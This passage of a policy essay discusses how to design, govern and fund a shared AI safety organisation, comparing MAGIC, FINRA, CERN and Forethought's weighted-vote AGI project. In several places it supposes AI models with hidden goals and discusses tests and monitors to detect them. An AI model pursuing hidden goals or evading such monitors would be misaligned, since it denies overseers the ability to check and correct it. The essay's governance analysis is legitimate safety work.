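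If the test survived all this, the members would jointly decide to require it, and no single developer could then refuse. A two-month delay for every member would not change their order in the race, though they would lose ground to developers outside the organisation. Governments could extend the rule to outsiders by refusing to import AI from countries without certification. Ho and colleagues compare this to aviation, where countries close their airspace to flights from places that do not meet international standards. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in 2026, reportedly without government oversight, could not impose such an import ban.

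The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a compulsory version, in which the government would make leading companies collaborate on safety research. It would sort AI work into three tiers:

- Green, for work that uses or extends existing large models, which companies could continue as before.
- Orange, for models slightly more powerful than GPT-4. Developers would have to disclose their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights private.
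- Red, for the largest training runs, which companies could carry out only in secure government data centres.

By late 2026 the leading developers' ordinary products were far more capable than GPT-4, so the orange tier as described in 2023 would no longer make sense, though the Foundation expected officials to adjust the tiers as AI advanced. Any organisation that makes methods compulsory will have the same problem, and should give its rules expiry dates so its members have to review them.

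### Is research or enforcement the bottleneck?

Campaigners for an inspectorate, who think enforcement matters more than further research, want governments to agree on red lines now and have inspectors verify compliance. They argue that companies have already made a start by promising at the 2024 Seoul summit to define when a risk becomes intolerable. Governments could make such limits binding first and settle the technical details later, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

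Their case is convincing where a good method exists and a company fails to use it, as OpenAI failed to use its monitors before the Hugging Face attack. It is less convincing where nobody has a reliable method. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the available tests could not rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. If a government banned models with hidden goals but had no way to find them, its inspectors could check only paperwork and computing power. Inspectors can enforce limits on computing power by counting chips, without understanding a model's goals, but such limits restrict safe and dangerous models alike.

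Inspectorates also have limits. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that plans for an AI inspectorate must account for the difficulties those agencies met. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* similarly argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. It would know where the biggest data centres were and could inspect them, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, but detecting a violation would not by itself stop it.

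In work funded by the Future of Life Institute, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an inspectorate and a joint project that would reinforce each other. This seems right, since inspectors could stop outsiders from racing ahead of the project, and the project's researchers could give inspectors better tests. A laboratory whose methods were compulsory would combine the two on a smaller scale. People who expect a catastrophe within months still have good reason to put enforcement first, because new research would probably come too late.

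### A body that builds AGI itself

If the organisation were the only one allowed to build AGI, it would have no competitors to race against. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the strictest version of this mandate. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Member countries would keep a directory of advanced chips, restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, and order cloud-computing companies to block anyone else's training runs above the limit. MAGIC would lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.

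Existing developers would have to stop all frontier training. They could keep making narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud. Some of their researchers might move to MAGIC, where they would work in a facility cut off from the internet, in teams that each knew only part of the project. They would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets. They would also have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving.

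MAGIC's researchers would first try to build a model that was about as capable as existing ones (GPT-4, at the time) and provably safe. Once they had, they would slowly make it more capable, stopping whenever they could not prove it safe. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, methods for proving that AI meets a specification are severely underdeveloped, and inadequate for language models. MAGIC might therefore never get beyond its first model, in which case the plan would amount to an indefinite ban. Some supporters would welcome that, but countries that joined for a share in the benefits of AGI might leave.

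Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree to give up a dangerous technology. But the makers of those chemicals could switch to a safer substitute. Under MAGIC, frontier developers would have no comparable replacement for their main business, which has grown enormously since 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether a ban is politically feasible.

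Brundage proposes a more gradual merger, in which a small but growing group of companies and countries would work together in four steps:

1. They would design and build chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable thieves.
2. They would share safety research, attack one another's models to find weaknesses, and turn their separate safety policies into one plan for developing stronger AI.
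3. They would pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They would distribute the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the AI.

Brundage expects the steps to overlap, but wants security and safety early because a poorly secured joint project would create a more powerful model for someone to steal. Companies would give up little at first. They might, for example, build data centres together while each kept its own chips. By the third step they would be sharing what they now guard most closely. The merger would probably speed up progress at that point, since no company today has most of the relevant computing power, but Brundage argues that a project far ahead of everyone else would have time to slow down when it ran into a safety problem.

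Companies would increase their commitments in turn. Company A might pledge 1% of its computing power, B might match it, and A might then raise its pledge to 3%. They could also sign an assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough others have signed. Brundage thinks a well-designed process would never expose a company to a major risk at any one moment.

That is true only if the steps stay small, and small steps are slow. If each company added two percentage points every three months, pledges would take more than six years to rise from 1% to 51%. If each company tripled its pledge every three months, it would reach 81% within a year, but the last step would commit 54% of its computing power at once. An assurance contract makes a large step safer because the other companies have to take it too. If AGI is only a few years away, the coalition would probably need such a contract.

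### Who would control the sole builder?

A sole builder would have little reason to skip the hidden-goals test, since no legitimate rival could overtake it during a two-month delay. But its leaders would decide whether to run the test and how to respond to the result. If they ignored a warning, no competitor could offer a safer model, and an outside regulator might lack the expertise to challenge them.

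The same people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Brundage acknowledges that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse, but adds that AI already threatens to concentrate power without such a project. If the alternative is a race that one company or country wins outright, a shared project could spread power more widely.

Brundage proposes building the AI in one project but spreading out the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept, and the most important decisions would need approval from a wider range of people. Some decisions might go to people chosen at random, so that a country with a secret AI project could not use its vote to slow everyone else down. For security, removing a model's weights from the data centre would take a highly visible series of decisions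 involving many people.

These safeguards would work best against a thief or a small group of plotters. They would be weaker against leaders backed by the country hosting the data centres, which could seize the buildings regardless of the voting rules. Brundage also leaves open how the project would handle military uses of AI, which governments would probably insist on. MAGIC's neutral location would reduce the danger of seizure, but its secrecy would make abuses harder for outsiders to notice. Its designers concede that putting all the research in one place could slow it down, and suggest as an alternative a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.

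Forethought's international AGI project and Ian Hogarth's "Island" proposal for a single secure laboratory would also have to deal with this concentration of power. A laboratory whose methods companies must use largely avoids it, because several companies would still build the models and could expose one another's mistakes. The drawback is that they would keep competing wherever the rules allowed.

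Founders need not decide at the start whether the organisation will train frontier models. Developers could build secure data centres, share safety research and agree on compulsory methods, as in Brundage's early steps, without ever training a model together. The founding agreement should require every member to consent again before the organisation trains frontier models. Otherwise, developers willing to share a test for hidden goals might stay out for fear of losing their business.

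## Who should govern it?

The people who govern a shared safety organisation will decide what it researches, whom it admits or expels, what it publishes, which methods its members must use and when to call for a slowdown. Members have different interests in each decision. If the organisation had a test for hidden goals, publishing the details would let outsiders use it but would also help developers train models to pass it. A member that helped write the publication rule could shape it to favour its own models. The leading developer would lose the most from a slowdown, so it has a reason to vote against one even when the danger is real. Trailing developers have a reason to vote for a slowdown that isn't needed.

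Some of these decisions are also much easier to reverse than others. The organisation can cancel a research project after a year, but it cannot take back a published method, and an expelled developer would probably stop giving inspectors access to its models.

### FINRA's board and what Hassabis would copy

FINRA, which regulates American brokers, gets most of its income from the firms it oversees. According to FINRA, its board in 2026 had twelve seats for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive.

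FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. It reserves three industry seats for large firms, one for mid-size firms, three for small firms and three for particular lines of business, such as brokers affiliated with insurers. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) explains that firms can vote only for candidates in their own size class, so the biggest brokers cannot fill all the industry seats. The board itself chooses the public governors from a list its nominating committee draws up, with no public election or government appointment.

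The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. The SEC (2007) approved the mix of public and industry board seats when FINRA's predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange, and FINRA needs the agency's approval to change that mix. Changes to fees, by contrast, take effect as soon as FINRA files them (SEC, 2026). A firm that FINRA fines or expels can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

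Hassabis would copy FINRA's industry funding, federal oversight and mixed board. He told Axios that independent members should hold the majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The rest would represent industry, open-source developers and the government, which has no seats under FINRA's by-law.

Hassabis did not say who would appoint the independent experts, how the board would vote, or how the companies would divide their seats. The division of seats matters more in AI than in broking because there are so few frontier developers. If each got a seat, the board would include every company whose models it judged.

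Choosing the experts would be difficult too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Those who knew the concepts tended to rate the risks differently from those who didn't. A famous computer scientist may therefore know little about the dangers the board has to judge, but requiring members to be experts in those dangers could select people who agree about them. Whoever appoints the experts would strongly influence how strict the body was.

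It is also unclear which agency would supervise it. Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. In July 2026 the White House was reportedly considering the SEC for this reason. SEC staff know securities markets, but they would have to judge whether a rule about deceptive AI models was any good.

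### How a public majority can fail

On a board of twelve public governors, ten industry governors and a chief executive, the industry can win a vote by 12 to 11 if the chief executive and one public governor side with it. The Council on Foreign Relations article of July 2026 warns of "composition drift", in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest shift over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities. The *FINRA Governance Review*, published by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, similarly argues that public governors who share the industry's outlook give only the appearance of protection.

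Under FINRA's rules, a governor who changes jobs can lose the seat at once if the other governors decide by majority vote that the governor no longer fits the seat's category and that this breaks the required balance. Such a rule can't be used against a governor whose sympathies change but whose job doesn't. The nominating committee needs only as many public governors as industry ones, so one public governor who sides with the industry could also influence who joins the board next.

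FINRA's board may soon lose its public majority. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) traces that majority to the SEC's 1996 finding that Nasdaq's dealers had gained undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly. The SEC made the predecessor bring in more outsiders. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public governors by one or two seats.

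FINRA's new board would have between 13 and 20 members. A board of 13 would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, so the industry governors could win any vote on their own. A board of 20 would have ten industry governors, nine public governors and the chief executive, so the industry governors would need one more vote. FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest, and that professional staff rather than governors decide on enforcement. Its audit committee would keep a public majority. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but FINRA is still funded by the brokers it fines.

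Founders of an AI body should expect its members to ask for more control once memories of the last accident fade. A law that fixed the balance of seats would be harder to change than a by-law that can be amended with only a supervisor's approval.

There is some evidence that FINRA is lenient despite its public majority. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement, as saying that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, who may gain from a tougher regulator, so it is not a neutral source, but zero is still surprisingly low.

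In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. This is a strong objection to the companies' planned Standards Authority, which would reportedly have no government supervisor, though it applies less to Hassabis's version.

### A federal agency or an international forum

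The heads of the other two leading companies prefer different kinds of oversight body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three proposals. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman wants a forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, led by the United States, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. All three want outsiders to test models before release and the United States to set the terms.

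Under Amodei's model, developers would have no votes. Officials would decide what to require, and a company that disagreed would have to persuade them or go to court. This prevents members from outvoting the public, though companies could still lobby the agency or hire its staff. The model also makes the organisation depend on whoever holds office. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, is a discouraging example. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. An agency that excludes anyone who has worked for a frontier developer will avoid some conflicts of interest but struggle to find people who understand frontier models.

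The IAEA, which Altman uses as his model, has a board of 35 countries. If a country breaks its commitments, the board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Altman's forum would have another means of pressure, because countries and companies that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

That threat works only if the models are hard to replace. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A country that could use Kimi instead would have less to fear from losing ChatGPT. Access to the American market would still matter to foreign developers, but it would have little influence on a government building a model for its own army.

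The choice between the three models would determine who could require the hidden-goals test. Amodei's agency could order every developer in the United States to run it. Hassabis's body could do the same once its reviews became compulsory, if the independent members voted to require the test. Altman's forum could make the test a condition of certification abroad as well, but more governments would probably have to agree to it.

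### One country, one vote at CERN

The CERN Council, which governs the particle physics laboratory, gives each member country two delegates, one representing the government and the other the country's scientists. Each country has a single vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, though in practice the council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. It sets the scientific programme, approves the budget and appoints the director-general. Rich countries pay more than poor ones, but their votes count the same, so a group of small countries could in principle outvote those that provide most of the budget.

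CERN's founders settled two of the most contentious matters in advance by writing a convention that bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A majority on the council therefore cannot decide to keep a discovery secret. A safety organisation could copy the publication rule for most of its research, but would need an exception for findings that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. Its founders would have to say who decides when the exception applies, since members could otherwise use it to hide embarrassing results.

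CERN's council can also act against non-member states. It suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended in November 2024.

CERN's system suits a joint laboratory better than a body that makes methods compulsory. Physicists from different countries want much the same accelerator, and no member loses its main industry if it is outvoted. The United States has most of the frontier developers, and it would be unlikely to let a majority of countries that have none decide how those developers must work. If the council could not make methods compulsory, its members could still agree on a research programme and let American companies use the results.

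### Forethought's weighted votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a more detailed voting system for an organisation that would build AGI. It is based on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, where votes were proportional to investment and the United States initially held a majority. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

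The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. A further 10% would go to countries in good standing, those that had agreed not to train frontier models outside the project. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to other countries and companies, but companies would get no votes. Each country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board.

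Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing which company develops the AI, setting limits on the values it is trained to have, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others to pass a major decision. All nine founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds required. If the eight allies had equal shares and one refused, the remaining founders would have about 65% and would need votes from countries outside the group.

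However, shares bought by companies would carry no votes, and neither would unsold shares. Most countries in good standing would probably fall short of the 1% needed for a board seat. Forethought doesn't say whether the two-thirds would be a share of all the equity or only of the voting equity. The table shows what would happen if it were only the voting equity.

| Equity that carries votes | The United States alone | All nine founders |
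|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 58% | 74% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 68% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% | 100% |

In the last two cases, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself. It would start with that share, before the project had sold any equity, and would keep it if companies bought nearly all the shares. The only check on the United States would then be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. Under that rule, any four allies could block a major decision, even if they held only 7.5% of the equity between them. But Forethought's draft treaty omits the rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote. Allies negotiating such a treaty would need to restore the rule, or require two-thirds of all the equity rather than two-thirds of the votes.

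The list of major decisions also leaves out starting to train a model, though it includes deploying one. The United States could therefore begin a larger training run on its own, as long as it stayed within the project's safety policy, which two-thirds of the votes would have approved. If the hidden-goals test flagged the project's newest model, the allies could stop its release but perhaps not further training. A veto over release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, for example.

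Forethought adds physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the votes. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These safeguards would work best while a model was in storage, because the project has to decrypt a model's weights somewhere to run it, and half the data centres would be in the United States.

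The next table compares who would hold each power under three of the models.

| Decision | Hassabis's standards body | CERN | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | The body chooses the tests; developers do most of the research | The council | A simple majority, so the United States |
| Admission | Any developer whose models score high enough | The council | Any country that invests and accepts the rules, unless two-thirds vote to exclude it |
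| Publication | Not specified | The convention requires it | Two-thirds to release a model's weights |
| Compulsory methods | The body, once its reviews become mandatory | None | Two-thirds for the safety policy |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one | None | Two-thirds for the safety policy, a simple majority within it |

Admission by test score is the hardest of these rules to abuse, because members cannot keep out a competitor they dislike. They could still try to influence the threshold. A high threshold would exempt a developer just below the frontier, and a low one would burden start-ups that have fewer lawyers and security staff.

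### Who can stop the work, and who can restart it?

Under ordinary voting rules, a project continues until a majority votes to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes making it easier to stop work in a US government project to build AGI. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme danger could immediately halt a training run, but the longer the halt lasted, the more senior the people who would have to approve it. Staff might have to justify the halt in a report within an hour, then refer it to a board a few hours later if the threat looked credible. The president could also order an immediate halt.

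Restarting would be much harder, because developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe, and more than a simple majority of the board would have to accept it. The same rule would apply before training began, after the main phase of training, before staff used the model internally and before each increase in the model's access. Changes that are easy to undo, such as a new way of testing, would need only a simple majority.

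Reversing the default has a large effect. If a board of nine needed a two-thirds vote to resume a paused training run, four doubtful members could keep it paused. If the board needed two-thirds to pause a run instead, four confident members could keep it going.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress establish the AGI project's board and its powers in law, because advisory boards are easy to ignore. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US agency that oversees nuclear weapons sites, is a good model for appointments. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AGI project's board could forbid training or internal use. It would judge only technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others, so that a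 few scientists don't end up running foreign policy.

A shared organisation would have to adapt this because its members would be competitors. An employee of one company should not be able to stop another company's training run with a phone call. Each developer could let its own staff halt its runs, and the shared board could decide when they may restart. Board members who work for a rival should not vote on restarts, since they would gain from a longer delay. Staff could still sabotage their own company's runs. As an alternative, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff request a pause, which safety officials must review quickly. This would reduce the risk of sabotage, but the review would slow the response to a danger that develops within minutes.

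The board would also need information from people other than those asking for permission. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an audit team to check whether staff follow the safety rules, and a separate team to estimate the risk before each step. If the people who decide whether to accept a risk also estimate it, they may be tempted to understate it.

### Speed, legitimacy and capture

A few companies could set up an organisation quickly, but they would be writing rules for themselves. Including more outsiders would make it more trustworthy but slower to set up. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose writers include former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that founders should accept some of that delay. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to treat an American body funded by industry as the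 judge of international standards. The article therefore recommends reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. It also recommends protected funding for tests in areas such as privacy, which neither companies nor security agencies have much reason to examine.

Reserved seats give outsiders a hearing but not control. On a board of 15 that decides by simple majority, two allied governments and two public-interest groups would need four more votes to block a proposal. If making a method compulsory required a two-thirds majority, they would need only two more votes to block it, but companies could also block strict rules more easily. It makes more sense to let a simple majority adopt a safety rule and require two-thirds to weaken it.

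The article's other remedy for capture is to divide the organisation. One part would define what "safe" means and take no money from AI companies. Another would build shared testing tools, which companies could pay for. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the evaluations. No one could then control the result by capturing only one part. But the division would also make it harder for a shared safety organisation to connect research with rules, which is its main advantage. Researchers who invented a test would need a dependable way to get it to the people writing the requirements.

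Secrecy could also weaken outside members. A body that tests unreleased models will discover things that governments want to classify, such as a new method of attack. If officials decide what to classify case by case, they may classify more and more, and board members without security clearance will end up voting on findings they cannot read. The article recommends agreeing on a channel for sharing sensitive information before the first such finding. A small cleared group in the intelligence agencies would pass on information about threats so that testers knew what to look for, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see a rating, the developer would get the confidential findings, and only cleared people would see the details of a dangerous capability.

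This seems a sensible arrangement for an American body, but it leaves unclear what an allied government would see. If foreign members got only the public rating, their seats would be worth much less.

Whoever pays to set up the organisation can insist on good governance before it has members to protect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned something similar in its Safeguarded AI programme, intending to fund a new research organisation and choose the team partly on how it would govern that organisation. A funder has the most influence before it hands over the money, so it should first settle the rules that are hardest to change later, such as who appoints the board.

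### Could China be a member?

Under Hassabis's plan, Chinese developers would have to pass the tests to sell frontier models in the United States, but the plan gives them no vote. Forethought would invite China to join but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not agree to that. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance to chip-making, to make Chinese membership more likely. If China bought all the equity on sale, it would be the second-largest voter, with 23% of the vote. It would still need partners with a little over 10% to block a major decision, and it could not stop the United States from making ordinary ones. China seems to have little reason to give up its own frontier training for this much influence.

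*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies build their joint project first and seek agreements with adversaries last. This is quicker to start, but China would then negotiate with a bloc that had already written the rules. China also has an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kahn describes as part of Beijing's effort to shape global AI governance.

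Rivals have governed a technical body together before. The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on the IAEA's first board in 1957. This was possible partly because the agency inspected civilian nuclear material and did not design weapons for either country. The same reasoning favours Chinese membership of a body that sets common rules and verifies limits, but not of a laboratory whose staff can examine American model weights.

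China's absence would matter most when the organisation called for a slowdown. Members would be asking their own developers to stop while Moonshot and others carried on, which would give the leading members a good argument for refusing. A separate council for slowdowns could include China without giving it a vote on research or access to anyone's models. Both countries would need a veto there, since neither would accept an order from the other. The council could not act until both governments believed the danger was serious, but a slowdown that either opposed would be unlikely to last.

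## Who should pay for it, and how much would it need?

A shared safety organisation needs money, computing power and skilled staff. A well-funded organisation may still fail to hire the few people who understand frontier models, and good researchers may lack the computing power for their experiments. An organisation that did research and testing mainly on its members' models could probably run on around $500 million a year. The leading developers could afford that, but it would be harder to collect the money without giving the funders control over the findings.

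### What existing bodies spend

| Body | Budget | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | $3 million in its 2025 financial year | A small staff, working groups and reports |
| AI Safety Fund | $12 million in total since 2023 | Grants to outside researchers |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | Testing and research, with over 100 technical staff |
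| FINRA | $1,224 million in 2026 | 3,812 staff who examine brokers and watch the markets |
| CERN | 1,232 million Swiss francs from member states in 2026 | Particle accelerators and the people who run them |

The AI Safety Fund's first two rounds gave 23 recipients about $9.2 million, or $400,000 each on average, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). One grant supported a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments on viruses. Developers and governments can now use that test, but grants of this size would not pay for training large models or keeping a permanent team of engineers.

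Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer guide, since it already tests unreleased models and does alignment research. Its annual budget of £66 million does not include its priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million for the institute, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put at $161 million. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if it all arrived in one year, but would raise it by only about 60% if spread over three.

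FINRA is a better guide to the cost of enforcing rules. The operating expenses in its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) come to about $321,000 per employee, including technology and offices. An AI standards body would examine far fewer firms than FINRA, which oversees thousands of brokers, but each examination would need scarcer experts and much more computing power.

### What computing power and salaries would add

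Petropoulos and colleagues estimated that their European institution, which would train cutting-edge models, would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. About €25 billion of that would go on data centres. They note that AI chips last about four years on average, so the institution would soon have to replace many of them. Even without the data centres, it would spend between €1.7 billion and €3.3 billion a year, which is more than CERN's member states contribute.

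A safety organisation can avoid most of this cost by studying its members' models, ideally on their premises. It would still want some computers of its own to train deliberately flawed models or repeat a developer's experiment without the developer's help.

Salaries are harder to avoid. Petropoulos and colleagues note that public bodies often have rigid pay scales, while AI companies compete fiercely for researchers. They cite EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, which added only 21 staff in 2023 and missed its target. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative team and a shortage of specialists. But Britain's institute hired people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so an interesting job close to government can make up for some lost pay. It may not make up for all of it, because researchers who leave a frontier developer may also give up shares that are rising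 quickly in value.

The following budget is only an illustration. It assumes that top researchers cost $1 million a year each, other staff cost the same as FINRA's, and an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour.

| Item | Quantity | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | $200 million |
| Other staff | 200 | $64 million |
| Computing power | 10,000 chips, running all year | $263 million |
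| Total | | $527 million |

The budget depends much more on the size of the organisation's own experiments than on researchers' pay. Doubling that pay would bring the total to $727 million, while renting 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 would bring it to about $2.9 billion.

The organisation could also borrow staff from its members. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that companies lend engineers to build shared testing tools while universities and governments train more evaluators, partly through scholarships that students repay by working in the public interest. It also recommends conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step towards working for a frontier company. Borrowed engineers make sense for building tools, but they would be a poor choice for judging a model because they would soon return to one of the companies under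 review.

### What a 1% levy would raise

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. A levy of 1% would have raised $170 million from this one company in three months. That is

- about 14 times everything in the AI Safety Fund;
- nearly twice the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute;
- about 14% of FINRA's annual operating expenses; and
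- around a tenth of what CERN's member states pay in a year.

At that rate the levy would raise $680 million a year, more than the illustrative budget of $527 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), and the levy would collect that much from Anthropic in about four days.

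A 1% levy would not pay for an institution that trains frontier models. The European proposal would cost at least €10 billion a year, which would be at least 15% of Anthropic's revenue if Anthropic paid for it alone.

AI revenue also changes too fast for a fixed percentage to give a steady budget. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so the levy would have raised $14 million. FINRA deals with smaller swings by returning surplus fees, and paid back $50 million in 2025 and $100 million in March 2026. It also tries to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. An AI body could instead set its budget first, then divide the bill among members according to their revenue.

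The companies could still object that they would owe a levy on revenue whether or not they made a profit. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and the levy would have increased that loss by 30%. A levy is also difficult to apply to a company such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising and uses AI throughout its products. The organisation's founders would have to decide how much of Google's revenue counts as AI revenue.

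A levy on training compute avoids this problem and charges for the activity that creates new risks. It would also apply to developers that train powerful models before they have many customers. But someone would have to measure each developer's training, and a company could save money by hiding some of it. The levy should exempt computing power used for safety experiments, but this exemption would tempt companies to relabel ordinary research as safety work. FINRA bases its main fees on a firm's gross revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff. An AI body could similarly base its levy on both revenue and training compute, so that a company would gain less by manipulating either figure.

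### What influence the money buys

| Source of money | Who gains influence |
|---|---|
| Flat membership fees | All members equally |
| Levy on revenue | The company with the most sales, if it is free to leave |
| Levy on training compute | The company that trains the most, if it is free to leave |
| State contributions | The governments that pay the most, even if votes are equal |
| Philanthropy | A few donors, especially when grants come up for renewal |
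| Endowment | Whoever appoints the trustees |
| Donated computing power | The donor, which also sets the terms of use |

If every member pays the same fee, none has a special claim on the organisation, but the fee has to be low enough for the smallest member to afford. Fees from member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year, divided equally among its six members, would be about $500,000 each. A budget of $527 million divided equally among six companies would cost each about $88 million, which would be a negligible expense for Google but might be a significant one for a new frontier developer.

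Under a levy, companies that can afford more pay more, so the largest payer's threat to leave is the most powerful. If a company that provided half the budget left, a reserve worth one year's spending would fill the gap for two years. The organisation would have time to find other money or make cuts, so the company could not force a quick change to a test result. A legal duty to pay would be better still, because the company could not leave while it sold frontier models.

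CERN bases member countries' contributions on national income. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the council sets the shares every three years by a two-thirds majority, using each country's average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. The council can cap what any country pays towards a programme and reduce the contribution of a country with special circumstances, such as a low income per person. CERN expects Germany to pay 20.4% of member contributions in 2026, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.17%. Germany and Estonia each have one vote, although Germany pays about 120 times as much.

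This works because even Germany pays only a fifth. If the G7 countries founded an AI body and used the same formula, the United States would owe more than half the budget. It could then threaten to leave in order to overturn votes it had lost. A cap would reduce this danger, but the other six countries would have to pay more. A cap could do less to limit the largest share if companies paid. With only three companies, at least one would have to provide at least a third of the budget.

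Philanthropists can act faster than governments and don't sell AI models. The AI Safety Fund's donors include Schmidt Sciences, two American foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. But donors are not always independent of the industry. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts public and philanthropic spending on safety at no more than the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The illustrative budget would exceed that total. CERN's convention sensibly allows its director-general to accept gifts only if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes.

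An endowment would give the organisation the most freedom once donors had handed over the money. If it could safely spend 4% a year, it would need £1.65 billion to match the budget of Britain's institute. At the third-quarter rate, a 1% levy on Anthropic would raise that in a little over three years. But a permanent endowment is badly suited to a problem that may become urgent within a few years. Spending the £1.65 billion over five years would provide £330 million a year, five times the institute's budget.

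Donated computing power can make an organisation look richer than it is. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Neither company is giving cash, as Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*.

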